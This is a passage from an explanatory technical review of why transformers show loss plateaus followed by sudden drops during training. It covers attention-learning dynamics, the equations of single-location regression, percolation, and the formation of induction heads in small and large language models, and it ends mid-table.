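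The bias toward repetitive output does not come from repetition in the training data. Gopalani and Hu also trained a model on running totals modulo 17, with inputs chosen so that two neighbouring answers are never equal. That model did not write the same number several times in a row, but it still used only a few different numbers, and the average cosine similarity of its hidden states rose to 0.8. A model trained to repeat its first input 16 times showed no noticeable loss plateau, and its similarity rose to about 0.5 after one training step. Transformers seem to learn repetitive output very easily, though Gopalani and Hu leave the reason open.

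Repetition and collapse are thus useful signs that this kind of model is stuck, but they may not be what keeps it stuck. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) compares standard training, in networks that are not transformers, with a method that sends the error back through the network by a different route. On one synthetic task, standard training stayed near a constant prediction for about as long as the alternative method but without full collapse, so collapse did not determine the length of the plateau there.

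### Changing attention during training

To test whether slow attention learning holds the transformer back, Gopalani and Hu ran one set of experiments in which they multiplied the head's scores on the right tokens by a constant, for every output except the first. A constant above 1 strengthens what the head has learned about which tokens to attend to, and a constant below 1 weakens it.

When the scores were multiplied by 10 from the first step, the model solved the task sooner, and cosine similarity peaked only briefly at about 0.6. When the multiplication began at step 25, 50 or 75, similarity fell at once, then repetition fell and the model converged on the solution. With constants of 0.5 and 0.2, the model took much longer to learn and kept repeating itself throughout the longer plateau. Scaling the same scores up or down therefore shortened or lengthened the plateau, which is more convincing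 than a speedup alone, since that might have come from a general effect on training.

In another set of runs, components from a fully trained model were held fixed while the rest trained from random weights. The attention pattern depends on both the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens and their positions) and the attention weights, so supplying the trained pattern required fixing both.

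| Components fixed at their trained values | Plateau in the loss | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and the attention weights that set the pattern | None | Similarity about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all attention weights | None, and slightly faster learning | Similarity about 0.15 |
| Feed-forward layer | Still there | Still there |
| Embeddings without attention weights | Still there | Still there |

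The last row shows that the embeddings cannot account for the benefit in the first two. What the head carries also has some effect, since similarity was lower in the second row, where the model started with trained weights for that too. But the attention pattern alone was enough to remove the plateau, as in the biography experiment, and a ready-made feed-forward layer was not.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result on another task, using a model with softmax attention and eight heads. The model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit records whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even, and the model has to discover which three. Its loss went through long plateaus and sharp drops, and at each drop the model learned a single output bit. During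 one drop that they examined closely, two heads shifted together from nearly uniform attention to the right input bits. When the researchers added a bonus to the scores of the right bits before the softmax, the model learned the task smoothly and almost instantly.

### Does attention have to wait for the output layer?

Parts of the model other than attention can also learn during a plateau, though these interventions could suggest otherwise. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, show that in some small tasks attention can't begin to improve until another part of the model has learned something.

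Their main task is to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, which the model has to identify from examples. A single head divides its attention among the symbols in the string, and each symbol i has an output weight β_i. If γ_i is the share of attention that symbol i receives, the model's answer is

f = Σ β_i γ_i − 1

with a target of +1 for yes and −1 for no. In the ideal solution, the special symbol has an output weight of 2, the others have 0, and all attention goes to the special symbol whenever it occurs. The answer is then 2 − 1 = 1 if the symbol is present and 0 − 1 = −1 if it is absent.

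Now suppose all output weights have the same value b, as they do if they all start at zero. The attention shares sum to one, so the answer is b − 1 however the head distributes its attention, and training does not shift attention in any direction. Training starts to shift it once the output layer gives the special symbol a higher weight than the others, because more attention to that symbol then makes the answer more accurate.

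In Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments with 50 symbols, the output weights separated first. Attention began to move around step 31 and was almost fully concentrated on the right symbol by step 127. They also proved that the order of updates matters. Training succeeds for every choice of special symbol when the output layer is updated once, attention then gets one large update, and the output layer is trained further. If attention is instead updated once at the start, from uniform attention, training fails for at least one choice of special symbol, no matter how long the output layer is trained afterwards.

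They suggest that this lag may help explain the abrupt learning Gopalani and Hu observed. The lag can hardly be the main cause on the moving-window sum, because the plateau remained even when components downstream of attention were already trained. If attention learned late mostly because other parts of the model were untrained, supplying some of those parts already trained should have helped more. The two findings are compatible if the rest of the model delays attention only briefly and attention is then slow to learn for reasons internal to it.

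The lag also seems to depend on model size. For strings that had to contain two special symbols, Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads. Training attention alone reached 94% accuracy, about the same as their three-stage procedure. They think that with several heads, some random output weights may favour a relevant symbol from the start. A full language model has far more heads, so the strict order they proved for one head may not apply.

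### The same signs in Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu looked for repetition and collapse in real language models too. They gave 100 school science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with sizes between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Each model generated eight tokens per question, and they compared the hidden states behind those tokens. The average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 in the untrained models and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many of the answers were a single token, such as a line break, repeated eight times.

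Repetition alone could produce some of this similarity. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes eight line breaks is processing nearly the same input at every position. But the results were similar when Gopalani and Hu drew tokens at random from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, so repetition is less likely to explain all of the similarity.

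The evidence from OLMo-2 is thinner because the earliest public checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model is from step 150. Similarity was about 0.93 at that step and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600, which shows the end of a collapse but not its beginning. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026), which tracked other early changes in how models represent words, had the same limitation and based its claims about when those changes began on Pythia alone.

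Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used another method and found an early collapse in both model families. They took the hidden state at the last token of many different texts and calculated how many independent directions these vectors effectively used. The number fell quickly at the start of training, while the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context, and then rose again. So during the collapse, the vectors were becoming alike across unrelated texts as well as within one answer.

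In Li and colleagues' measurements, the collapse coincided with warm-up, the start of training when the learning rate gradually increases, so warm-up might contribute to the collapse. But warm-up is unlikely to be essential, since Gopalani and Hu's small model collapsed at a constant learning rate.

These checks support the claim that repetition and collapse occur early in real pretraining, but they don't link either to a plateau. Li and colleagues describe the loss of Pythia and OLMo-2 as falling almost steadily, so the collapse happens while these models are generally improving, not during a standstill as in the small model. Gopalani and Hu also had no ideal attention pattern to compare the language models with, and they did not intervene on the models' training. The explanation that slow attention learning produces both the collapse and the delay therefore rests on evidence from the small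 tasks.

### Hidden progress

Researchers use the term "hidden progress" for improvement inside a model that its loss does not yet reflect. In both the biography model and the moving-window-sum model, attention became better suited to the task while the loss was flat, and supplying suitable attention at the start removed the plateau. Either finding alone would be weaker evidence of hidden progress, because a change during the plateau might have had nothing to do with its end, and supplying suitable attention does not show when a model would have developed it on its own.

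Progress of this kind is possible even without attention. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) proves that, under specific assumptions, a simple type of network can find all the input directions that matter for the task while its loss stays close to that of a network that always outputs zero. Fitting a new output layer to the network's internal features at that point would already improve its predictions. This can happen because training that starts from very small weights can reorganise the features while the network's output is still tiny.

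The attention progress measure rose throughout training in the moving-window-sum model, but in the biography model, attention patterns first became less useful than those of an untrained network. During part of a plateau, then, a model can be undoing what it learned just before the plateau began.

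## Why does learning stall and then speed up?

A model given good attention patterns from the start has no plateau, but this doesn't explain why a model takes so long to form them by itself or why it then improves so quickly. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the delay in the biography task to a problem of credit assignment, the process by which training determines which parts of a network to change after a bad prediction.

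### Where the corrections go

Suppose the model gives "Shanghai" too low a probability at the end of "James Frida Zhu is a native of". The training program calculates how the output should change, then works backwards along the connections that produced it. An attention head's output is a mixture of vectors from earlier tokens, and each token's attention weight scales the correction that reaches its vector. In a text of 100 tokens with uniform attention, each token gets 1% of the correction, including dozens that have nothing to do with Zhu's birthplace. The feed-forward layers at "Zhu", which should learn to store the birthplace, therefore hardly change in response to the error.

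Once a head gives 90% of its attention to the name, most of the correction goes there. Zucchet and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis. Their patching experiment confirmed its main prediction, that better attention patterns make facts faster to learn, but it measured the loss, not the corrections themselves. They think a model could learn the task without such a head, for instance if the vectors at name tokens became very large, but that it would do so slowly and probably generalise badly.

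The attention scores have a similar problem. Training raises the score of "Zhu" only if more information from "Zhu" would improve the prediction. Early on, the vector at "Zhu" contains nothing about Shanghai, so more attention to it would not help. Training therefore does not increase the attention to the name, and with so little attention on it, the model learns little about the name.

### Two equations for a plateau

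Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reduced this mutual dependence to two equations. In their task, called single-location regression, the model reads T random vectors of d numbers each. It has to output W\*x_T, which is the last vector transformed by a fixed matrix W\* that the model does not know. The other T − 1 vectors are irrelevant. The model is a single simplified attention layer:

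y = W × Σ softmax(a)_t x_t

The model has one adjustable score a_t for each position and one adjustable matrix W. To solve the task, it must put all its attention on the last position and make W equal to W\*. The scores depend only on position, so a token's content cannot affect where the model attends.

The analysis assumes that training follows the average loss over all possible data in infinitely small steps. Attention starts out uniform and W starts at zero. Under these conditions, two numbers describe the whole state of the model. One is w, which measures how far W has moved towards W\*. It starts at 0 and should end at √d. The other is Δa, the score of the relevant token minus the score of any other token. It determines the relevant token's share of attention, α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa)), which starts at 1/T. The two numbers change as follows:

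dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) × [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(T − 1)) ]

√d − αw is the remaining error. In the equation for w, this error is multiplied by α, so the weights learn slowly while the relevant token gets little attention. The subtracted term arises because W also transforms the irrelevant tokens, which adds noise to the output and penalizes large weights while attention is spread out. In the equation for Δa, the error is multiplied by w, so attention learns slowly while w is small. The final term also pushes attention towards the relevant token, because concentrating attention reduces the noise.

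At the start w is zero, so attention does not move at all. The weights do move, but only at a rate of 1/(√d × T). With d = 64 and T = 512, that is 1/4,096 per unit of time. Solving the equations numerically for these values gives approximately the following:

| Time | Weights w (ideal: 8) | Attention to the relevant token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.500 |
| 3,650 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.500 |
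| 5,050 | 2 | 1.6% | 0.496 |
| 5,250 | 3 | 17% | 0.44 |
| 5,300 | 5.2 | 85% | 0.10 |

Over the first 5,050 units of time, the loss falls by less than 1%. Over the next 250, it falls by nearly 80%, even though the data and training settings stay the same. The weights and attention reinforce each other throughout, but the effect is weak while both are tiny. The softmax adds to the acceleration because, while attention is small, a steady rise in the score difference makes attention grow exponentially.

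Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues checked that the result holds without the idealised conditions. When they trained the simplified layer from random weights on random batches of 32 sequences, with T and d both 256, the two equations still predicted the loss, weights and attention quite accurately.

### How long the plateau lasts

To estimate the length of the plateau, they replaced the equations with linear ones that hold near the starting point:

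dw/dt = (1 + Δa)/(√d × T)

dΔa/dt = w/(√d × T)

From these it follows that w at first grows in proportion to time and Δa in proportion to time squared, so the weights lead and attention lags. The time needed for the loss to fall by a fraction ε of its initial value is

T_ε = (√d × T / 2) × ln(ε × √d × T)

where the square root covers only d. For ε = 0.8, meaning a fall to a fifth of the initial loss, and d = 64, the formula gives about 16,600 units of time at T = 512 and about 36,000 at T = 1,024. A version in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which adds about 8% to both numbers.

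These figures are about three times too long because the formula uses the linear equations far outside the range where they hold. At 16,600 units of time, those equations put w at about 29, when its ideal value is 8. They also let attention grow in proportion to 1 + Δa, while a softmax makes it grow like e^Δa. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues also fitted a power law to simulations of the full equations and got 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49. This gives about 5,600 units at T = 512, close to the 5,300 in the table, and 11,100 at T = 1,024.

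If we keep the exponential and drop the small terms, dividing one equation by the other gives Δa = w²/2, and attention takes off after about 1.25 × √d × T units, or 5,100 in this example. This estimate has no logarithm, so the scaling is the reliable part of the formula. The plateau becomes about twice as long when the context length doubles, and about 1.4 times as long when the dimension doubles.

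### The same task in a real transformer

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token could be anywhere in the sequence and an extra number in each vector showed whether it was the relevant one. The main model had two layers with four heads each and used Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight separately. Its loss also plateaued and then dropped sharply, and the length of the plateau again followed a power law, but with different exponents. To find out why, they trained a smaller transformer with Adam and, separately, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights.

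| Model | Exponent of dimension d | Exponent of context length T |
|---|---|---|
| The two equations | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| One layer, one head, SGD | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |

With SGD, the exponent for context length is close to the theory, so Adam accounts for much of the difference there. Adam also made the plateau much shorter, by a factor of almost 100 on the hardest versions of the task. But the exponent for dimension is more than twice the theoretical value with either optimizer. In the main transformer, doubling the dimension makes the plateau about 2.4 times as long, while the theory predicts 1.4 times. The theory correctly predicts the plateau and what lengthens it, but it predicts the size of these effects poorly.

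When the relevant token stayed in the same position throughout training, the exponent for context length dropped to about 0.3, probably because position is easier to learn from than the extra number. Model size had little effect on the plateau's length. According to the fitted law, doubling the number of heads lengthens the plateau by about 12%, and doubling the number of layers lengthens it by about 4%.

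The second experiment in the paper uses a task that does not force the model to use sparse attention. In associative recall, the model reads a list of pairs and then a query, such as "Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A, Z", and must give the query's partner, here "Y". Transformers usually solve this with an induction head and a second head that supports it, and this solution needs two sparse attention patterns. A four-layer transformer again plateaued and then suddenly improved. The number of steps to reach 5% accuracy followed 0.55 × N_tokens^0.79 × N_pairs^2.25, where N_tokens is the vocabulary size and N_pairs is the number of pairs in the list.

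Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the plateau almost five times as long. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues suggest the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two attention patterns jointly, and each contributes to it. This can't be the whole explanation if each pattern behaves as in the regression task, because two exponents of 0.99 add up to only about 2, and two of 0.80 to 1.6. The two patterns did form together, in layers 3 and 4, and the learning curve had only one jump.

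The same mutual reinforcement can arise without attention. Once attention begins to rise, the loss in the regression model is approximately (αw − √d)²/(2d), which depends on the product of α and w. Two consecutive linear layers also multiply each other's weights, and they can learn abruptly when those weights start small. This may help explain why Hawk, the recurrent model in the biography study, has a plateau without any attention heads, since corrections in Hawk have to travel back along the path that carries the name forward.

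### Do the weights or the attention patterns come first?

In the regression model, the weights change before attention does. In the biography model, Zucchet and colleagues found that attention circuits form before the feed-forward layers store facts. These findings compare different things, so they need not conflict.

The regression model applies the same matrix W in every sequence to whatever attention has selected. The biography model has to store 384,000 separate facts, six for each of 64,000 people, and mostly does so at the position of the name, before the late heads fetch the attribute. The regression model has no equivalent store of individual facts.

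Which part appears to learn first also depends on whether one looks at when learning starts or when it finishes. When attention to the relevant token reaches 17% in the table above, w is at 3 out of 8, so most of the weights' learning is still to come. If one looked only at when the weights had become good enough to solve the task, attention would seem to come first here too. The biography model may likewise need to learn some weak associations between names and attributes before attending to names helps. These associations could easily have too little effect on the attribute loss to be noticed, just as the first quarter of the weights' growth hardly changes the loss in the regression model.

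Theoretical work on other small models supports the idea that attention starts learning after other parts of the model. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses training from very small initial weights and finds that the weights that set the attention pattern stay near zero throughout the first stage, while other weights become organised. As in the regression model, this happens because a small change in the attention pattern at the starting point has no effect on the loss. Han and Ghoshdastidar found the same order in their task of detecting a symbol in a string, and they cite earlier studies in which attention also learned slowly at first, including one on induction heads.

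Han and Ghoshdastidar also proved that a model with one head cannot solve their task in general if only its attention or only its output weights are trained. However the other part is fixed, there is some target symbol for which training cannot make the loss arbitrarily small. Training the output weights alone is enough if the model has one head permanently assigned to each of the d symbols. But they proved that, under a mild limit on the size of the output weights, a number of heads well below √d is too few.

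### What happens if attention learns faster?

Since weights and attention depend on each other, their relative learning speeds should matter. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) studies this in a one-layer model. The query-key weights determine where the head attends, and the output-value weights determine what it does with the information. Each input sequence belongs to one of several classes. Some tokens occur in only one class, so they reveal the class, while others are common to all classes.

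When all weights start at zero, one number describes the strength of each set of weights. As in the regression model, the query-key weights cannot change until the output-value weights have changed. After that, until attention is almost fully concentrated, the output-value strength grows like ln t and the query-key strength like r × (ln t)², where r is the learning rate of the query-key weights divided by that of the output-value weights. Nearly all attention ended up on the informative tokens with r = 100, but it stayed close to uniform with r = 0.01, even though the loss still approached zero.

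A similar effect appeared in real language data. On a task about whether verbs agree with their subjects, training a one-layer model with a query-key learning rate 100 times higher than normal barely changed its accuracy, which went from 92.4% to 93.4%. But the share of examples in which the model put a large part of its attention on the relevant words rose from 42% to 77%.

These results show that a model does not always need sparse attention to solve a task, even if a few tokens contain all the relevant information. In the task Vashisht and Ramaswamy analysed, irrelevant tokens do little harm, and stronger output-value weights can make up for weak attention. In the regression task, stronger weights would also amplify the noise from hundreds of irrelevant tokens, so attention has to become sparse.

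Their experiments concern how sharp attention becomes, so we can't tell from them whether faster attention learning shortens a plateau. According to the regression equations, it would. If attention and the weights had separate learning rates, the plateau's length would be inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the two rates, so making attention learn four times as fast would halve the plateau.

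### Is the model in a flat region of the loss landscape?

The loss landscape is a picture of how the loss depends on all the weights. A saddle point is a flat spot from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training moves downhill at a speed proportional to the slope, so it slows near a saddle point until it has moved far enough along a downward direction. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the randomness of training helps models leave saddle points, but that they can still spend most of training near one.

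Zucchet and colleagues name this as one possible explanation of the biography plateau. It is compatible with the credit-assignment argument, in which the loss surface is nearly flat because neither the weights nor the attention pattern can improve the predictions much while the other is poor. The regression model starts close to such a point. Its weights start changing immediately, so the slope there is very small but not zero.

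A model may pass near several saddle points in succession, learning something new each time it leaves one. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies this in a layer with several attention heads, on a task where some earlier positions matter more than others. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that researchers have not yet fully established the link between these dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers.

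### Has the model seen too few examples?

The other explanation Zucchet and colleagues name is statistical. The model may first need to see several biographies of the same person, which would fit the fact that the plateau lengthens almost in proportion to the number of people.

But slow optimisation could produce similar growth. In the regression task, the plateau also lengthens as the dimension increases, even though the equations describe training on the average over all possible data. A plateau can therefore occur without a shortage of data. In associative recall, the plateau's length grew with the vocabulary to the power of 0.79, which is also close to proportional.

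The patching experiment is also hard to explain by a shortage of examples alone. The second model trained on the same biographies as the reference model but learned facts without a plateau, so the reference model saw enough biographies during its plateau to start learning individual facts, given suitable attention. It is still possible that a model needs many examples to discover which attention pattern to use, which would be a weaker version of the statistical explanation. The experiment cannot rule this out because the borrowed patterns came from a model that had already seen those examples.

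### Does the data have a threshold?

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trace a delay in learning to the structure of the data. They trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. A man and a lawyer belong to the same class and can both walk or be tall, while a telephone belongs to another class and can ring. Each entity is paired with 15% of the properties in its class. The model had to produce valid sentences, unscramble sentences, and write sentences containing given words.

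The model learned to write grammatical sentences within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which verbs can connect which subjects and objects, but it chose the right descriptive properties only slightly more than 10% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. After roughly 10,000 steps, performance began to rise again and reached 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues calculated that remembering the pairs it had seen could account for at most 20%, so the model must have been inferring which other pairs were valid.

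To explain the delay, they compared learning to percolation, the process by which separate clusters in a network join up as connections are added at random. In this comparison, each entity and each property is a dot, and a line joins two dots if the model has seen them together. If "man" and "lawyer" are both joined to "walk", and "man" is also joined to "tall", a path connects "lawyer" to "tall". The model could then infer that a lawyer can be tall without having seen that combination. With few lines, most dots are isolated or in small clusters, and such inferences rarely work. Once the number of lines passes about √(E × K), where E is the number of entities and K the number of properties, one cluster begins to include a large share of the dots. A single class in this language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so this happens after the model has seen about 400 of the 162,000 possible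 pairs.

If learning follows this process, the number of steps before the final improvement should grow with the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues found this for the choice of descriptive properties. For unscrambling sentences, the delay grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, and when they doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for this. The theory also predicts how the delay changes but not how long it lasts, since 10,000 batches of sentences probably contain far more than the few thousand pairs needed to connect all ten classes.

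Percolation cannot explain the plateau in the biography task. The program draws each attribute independently, so knowing that two people were born in Shanghai reveals nothing about where either works, and a model cannot infer a missing fact from facts about other people. In the artificial language, however, slow attention learning and a threshold in the data could both contribute to the delay. Training-time attention patching could help separate the two effects. If the data has to cross a threshold first, a model given ready-made attention patterns should still plateau until it has seen enough pairs.

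## What happens when induction heads form in a language model?

Most of the plateaus described so far come from artificial tasks, but induction heads form when a model trains on ordinary text, and quickly enough to affect the shape of the overall loss curve. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, even random pairs that never occur in real text.

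### How the circuit copies

Suppose a text begins "Mrs Dursley was thin. Mrs" and the model has to predict the next word. For simplicity, let's treat each word as one token and ignore the full stop.

A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. Every position then holds two pieces of information:

| Position | Token | Token before it, added by the previous-token head |
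|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs |
| 3 | was | Dursley |
| 4 | thin | was |
| 5 | Mrs | thin |

The induction head, in a later layer, works at position 5. It compares the current token, "Mrs", with the entries in the last column and finds a match at position 2. It therefore attends to position 2, where the token is "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

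The standard construction needs two layers because a head computes each attention score from only two positions, the current one and the one it might attend to. In the first layer, position 2 contains "Dursley" and nothing about the word before it. A first-layer head could learn to attend from "Mrs" to surnames, but it couldn't distinguish a surname that followed "Mrs" from one that followed "Mr". An earlier layer has to write that information at position 2. A single layer can do the task in principle, but *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites a proof that the layer's vectors would have to be exponentially larger.

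Some models seem to use another two-layer construction. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an early head that attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position number. The later head then attends to the position after that one, which holds "Dursley".

### The phase change in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning means using information from earlier in a text to predict what comes next, without changing the model's weights. The induction heads they considered included some that match similar words as well as identical ones.

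"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers and trained on about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint roughly every 50 million. Some of the small models were attention-only, meaning they had no feed-forward layers, which makes them easier to analyse. The large ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. These two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

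The test for induction heads had each model read a sequence of 25 random tokens four times in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, which is where an induction head should attend. Because the tokens are random, grammar and memorised phrases don't help, so a high score shows that the head is matching repeated sequences.

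In every model with more than one layer, the difference between the two positions grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in it. Several heads developed high prefix-matching scores during the same stretch of training. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

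Olsson and colleagues place this phase change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their main argument, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. But in their description of the small models, they put it at roughly 1 to 3 billion. Later papers quote different figures partly for this reason. The large models' checkpoints are too far apart to resolve the difference, because the step number doubles each time. One checkpoint is at 2.15 billion tokens and the next is at about 4.3 billion or later, so at most one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion.

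The small models' learning rate was still warming up until 1.5 billion tokens, so the earlier window casts some doubt on the claim that the phase change coincided with no scheduled change in the training settings. Warm-up can't be the whole explanation, though, because the small one-layer models had no phase change.

During the phase change, the overall loss also fell more steeply than just before or after, which made a small bump in the curve. The loss is averaged over so many tokens that only a widespread change in the model's predictions would be visible in it. Before the phase change, the benefit of a longer context had plateaued, though the overall loss had not. Until then, predictions largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text; afterwards, they continued to improve beyond that point.

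Olsson and colleagues compared the model's losses on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed, to see which predictions had changed. Most of the changes were at repeated words. The model got much better at predicting "leys", the end of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again. An induction head would produce both changes. This is one passage chosen as an illustration, but a general improvement in language modelling would not explain the error on "Mrs Potter".

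After the phase change, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so the difference in loss between two later positions doesn't show it. The mechanism may also change during the rest of training, even though the score stays constant. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling, so a model may need new methods to maintain the same gap.

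### Moving the phase change and removing the heads

If induction heads cause the improvement, then making them easier to form should bring it forward. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing how heads compute attention scores. A head compares a vector from the current position, called the query, with a vector from each visible position, called the key. In their "smeared key" models, each key also includes some of the key from the position before it:

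new k_j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the original key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns separately. If s is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" is nearly the key for "Mrs". A head can then find "Dursley" by looking for "Mrs", without relying on an earlier layer.

As predicted, one-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The timing of induction head formation and of the improvement in in-context learning changed together. This is better evidence than the original coincidence, because a change designed to help one specific mechanism also shifted the improvement. But it shows only that this mechanism can produce such an improvement in small models, and large models may have other mechanisms as well.

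The second causal test was ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran a checkpoint once and recorded all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads' patterns fixed to the recorded ones. This removes the head's contribution to the prediction but preserves its effect on other heads' attention. If a previous-token head is ablated, for instance, the induction heads still attend to the right token. The method therefore tests induction heads directly, but it can understate the importance of the heads they depend on.

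After more than 50,000 such ablations, they concluded that almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads improved the in-context learning score. They think this is because some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so the context makes more of a difference when removing a head weakens general knowledge.

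Ablations are easy to interpret in attention-only models because the output is nearly a sum of what the heads contribute. Feed-forward layers make the results less clear, and Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small attention-only models | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
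| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In large models, some induction heads may do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that scored highly on prefix matching also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped with lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model had to give the number, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples make it plausible that the circuit can match meanings as well as identical tokens, but a few selected heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

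The simple account of the circuit is also incomplete in small models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports replacing learned attention patterns with idealised ones in two-layer models. A head that always attended to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the original head. An induction head that attended only to exact matches and the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Allowing it to match two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

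### Three parts that have to form together

A circuit with several parts might be slow to form because each part is little use until the others exist. Singh and colleagues tested this idea on their task, which gives the model two labelled images and a third to label. The previous-token head adds information about each image to the label that follows it. The induction head then attends to the label whose added information matches the third image, and copies that label.

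Singh and colleagues used a method called clamping, which fixes some of the model's internal values at every training step while everything else learns. The attention patching done during training in the biography experiment is one form of clamping, but Singh and colleagues could also fix other parts of the computation, such as what a head copies. To keep the results simple, they kept only one head active in the second layer.

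| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention pattern of the previous-token head | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
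| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth fall |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | A smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the phase change, a sudden drop in loss, comes mainly from three interacting subcircuits: the previous-token head, the matching of the current item with earlier ones, and the copying of the answer to the output. The sudden drop remained as long as at least two of these still had to form. When only matching or only copying was left to learn, the loss fell more or less smoothly. Researchers had paid little attention to copying because they had often assumed it was easy to learn.

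They explain the effect with a toy model in which training adjusts three vectors until their product reaches a target. The same thing happens with single numbers. Suppose a, b and c each start at 0.1 and their product should be 1. The correction to a is b × c times the remaining error, or about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 while a is still 0.1, the correction to a is 0.9, about 90 times as large. This is the same mutual reinforcement that produced the plateau in the regression model, but with three factors instead of two.

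Knowing the parts also helps explain why some data delay the phase change. Singh and colleagues normally used 50 classes of images and five labels, and adding more of either delayed the phase change. When they clamped two subcircuits and let the third learn, they found that more classes slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. This makes sense, since more classes give the model more images to tell apart, and more labels give it more possible answers to produce. They suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, though they did not test this on language.

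Each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task nearly perfectly when it was the only one active during training, but the phase change then came later. The full model also had three previous-token heads, which were not paired with particular induction heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes similar duplication in a two-layer language model with two previous-token heads and two induction heads.

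### From single tokens to pairs

It is hard to tell what strategy a model uses on ordinary text before its induction heads form. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed a task for which they could calculate the predictions of several strategies and compare them with the model's.

They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each sequence used two or three symbols and its own randomly drawn set of probabilities, so the model had to work them out from the sequence itself. Take this example with two symbols:

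A B B A B B A B A B B A

The model could estimate the chance that the next symbol is B in three ways:

| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
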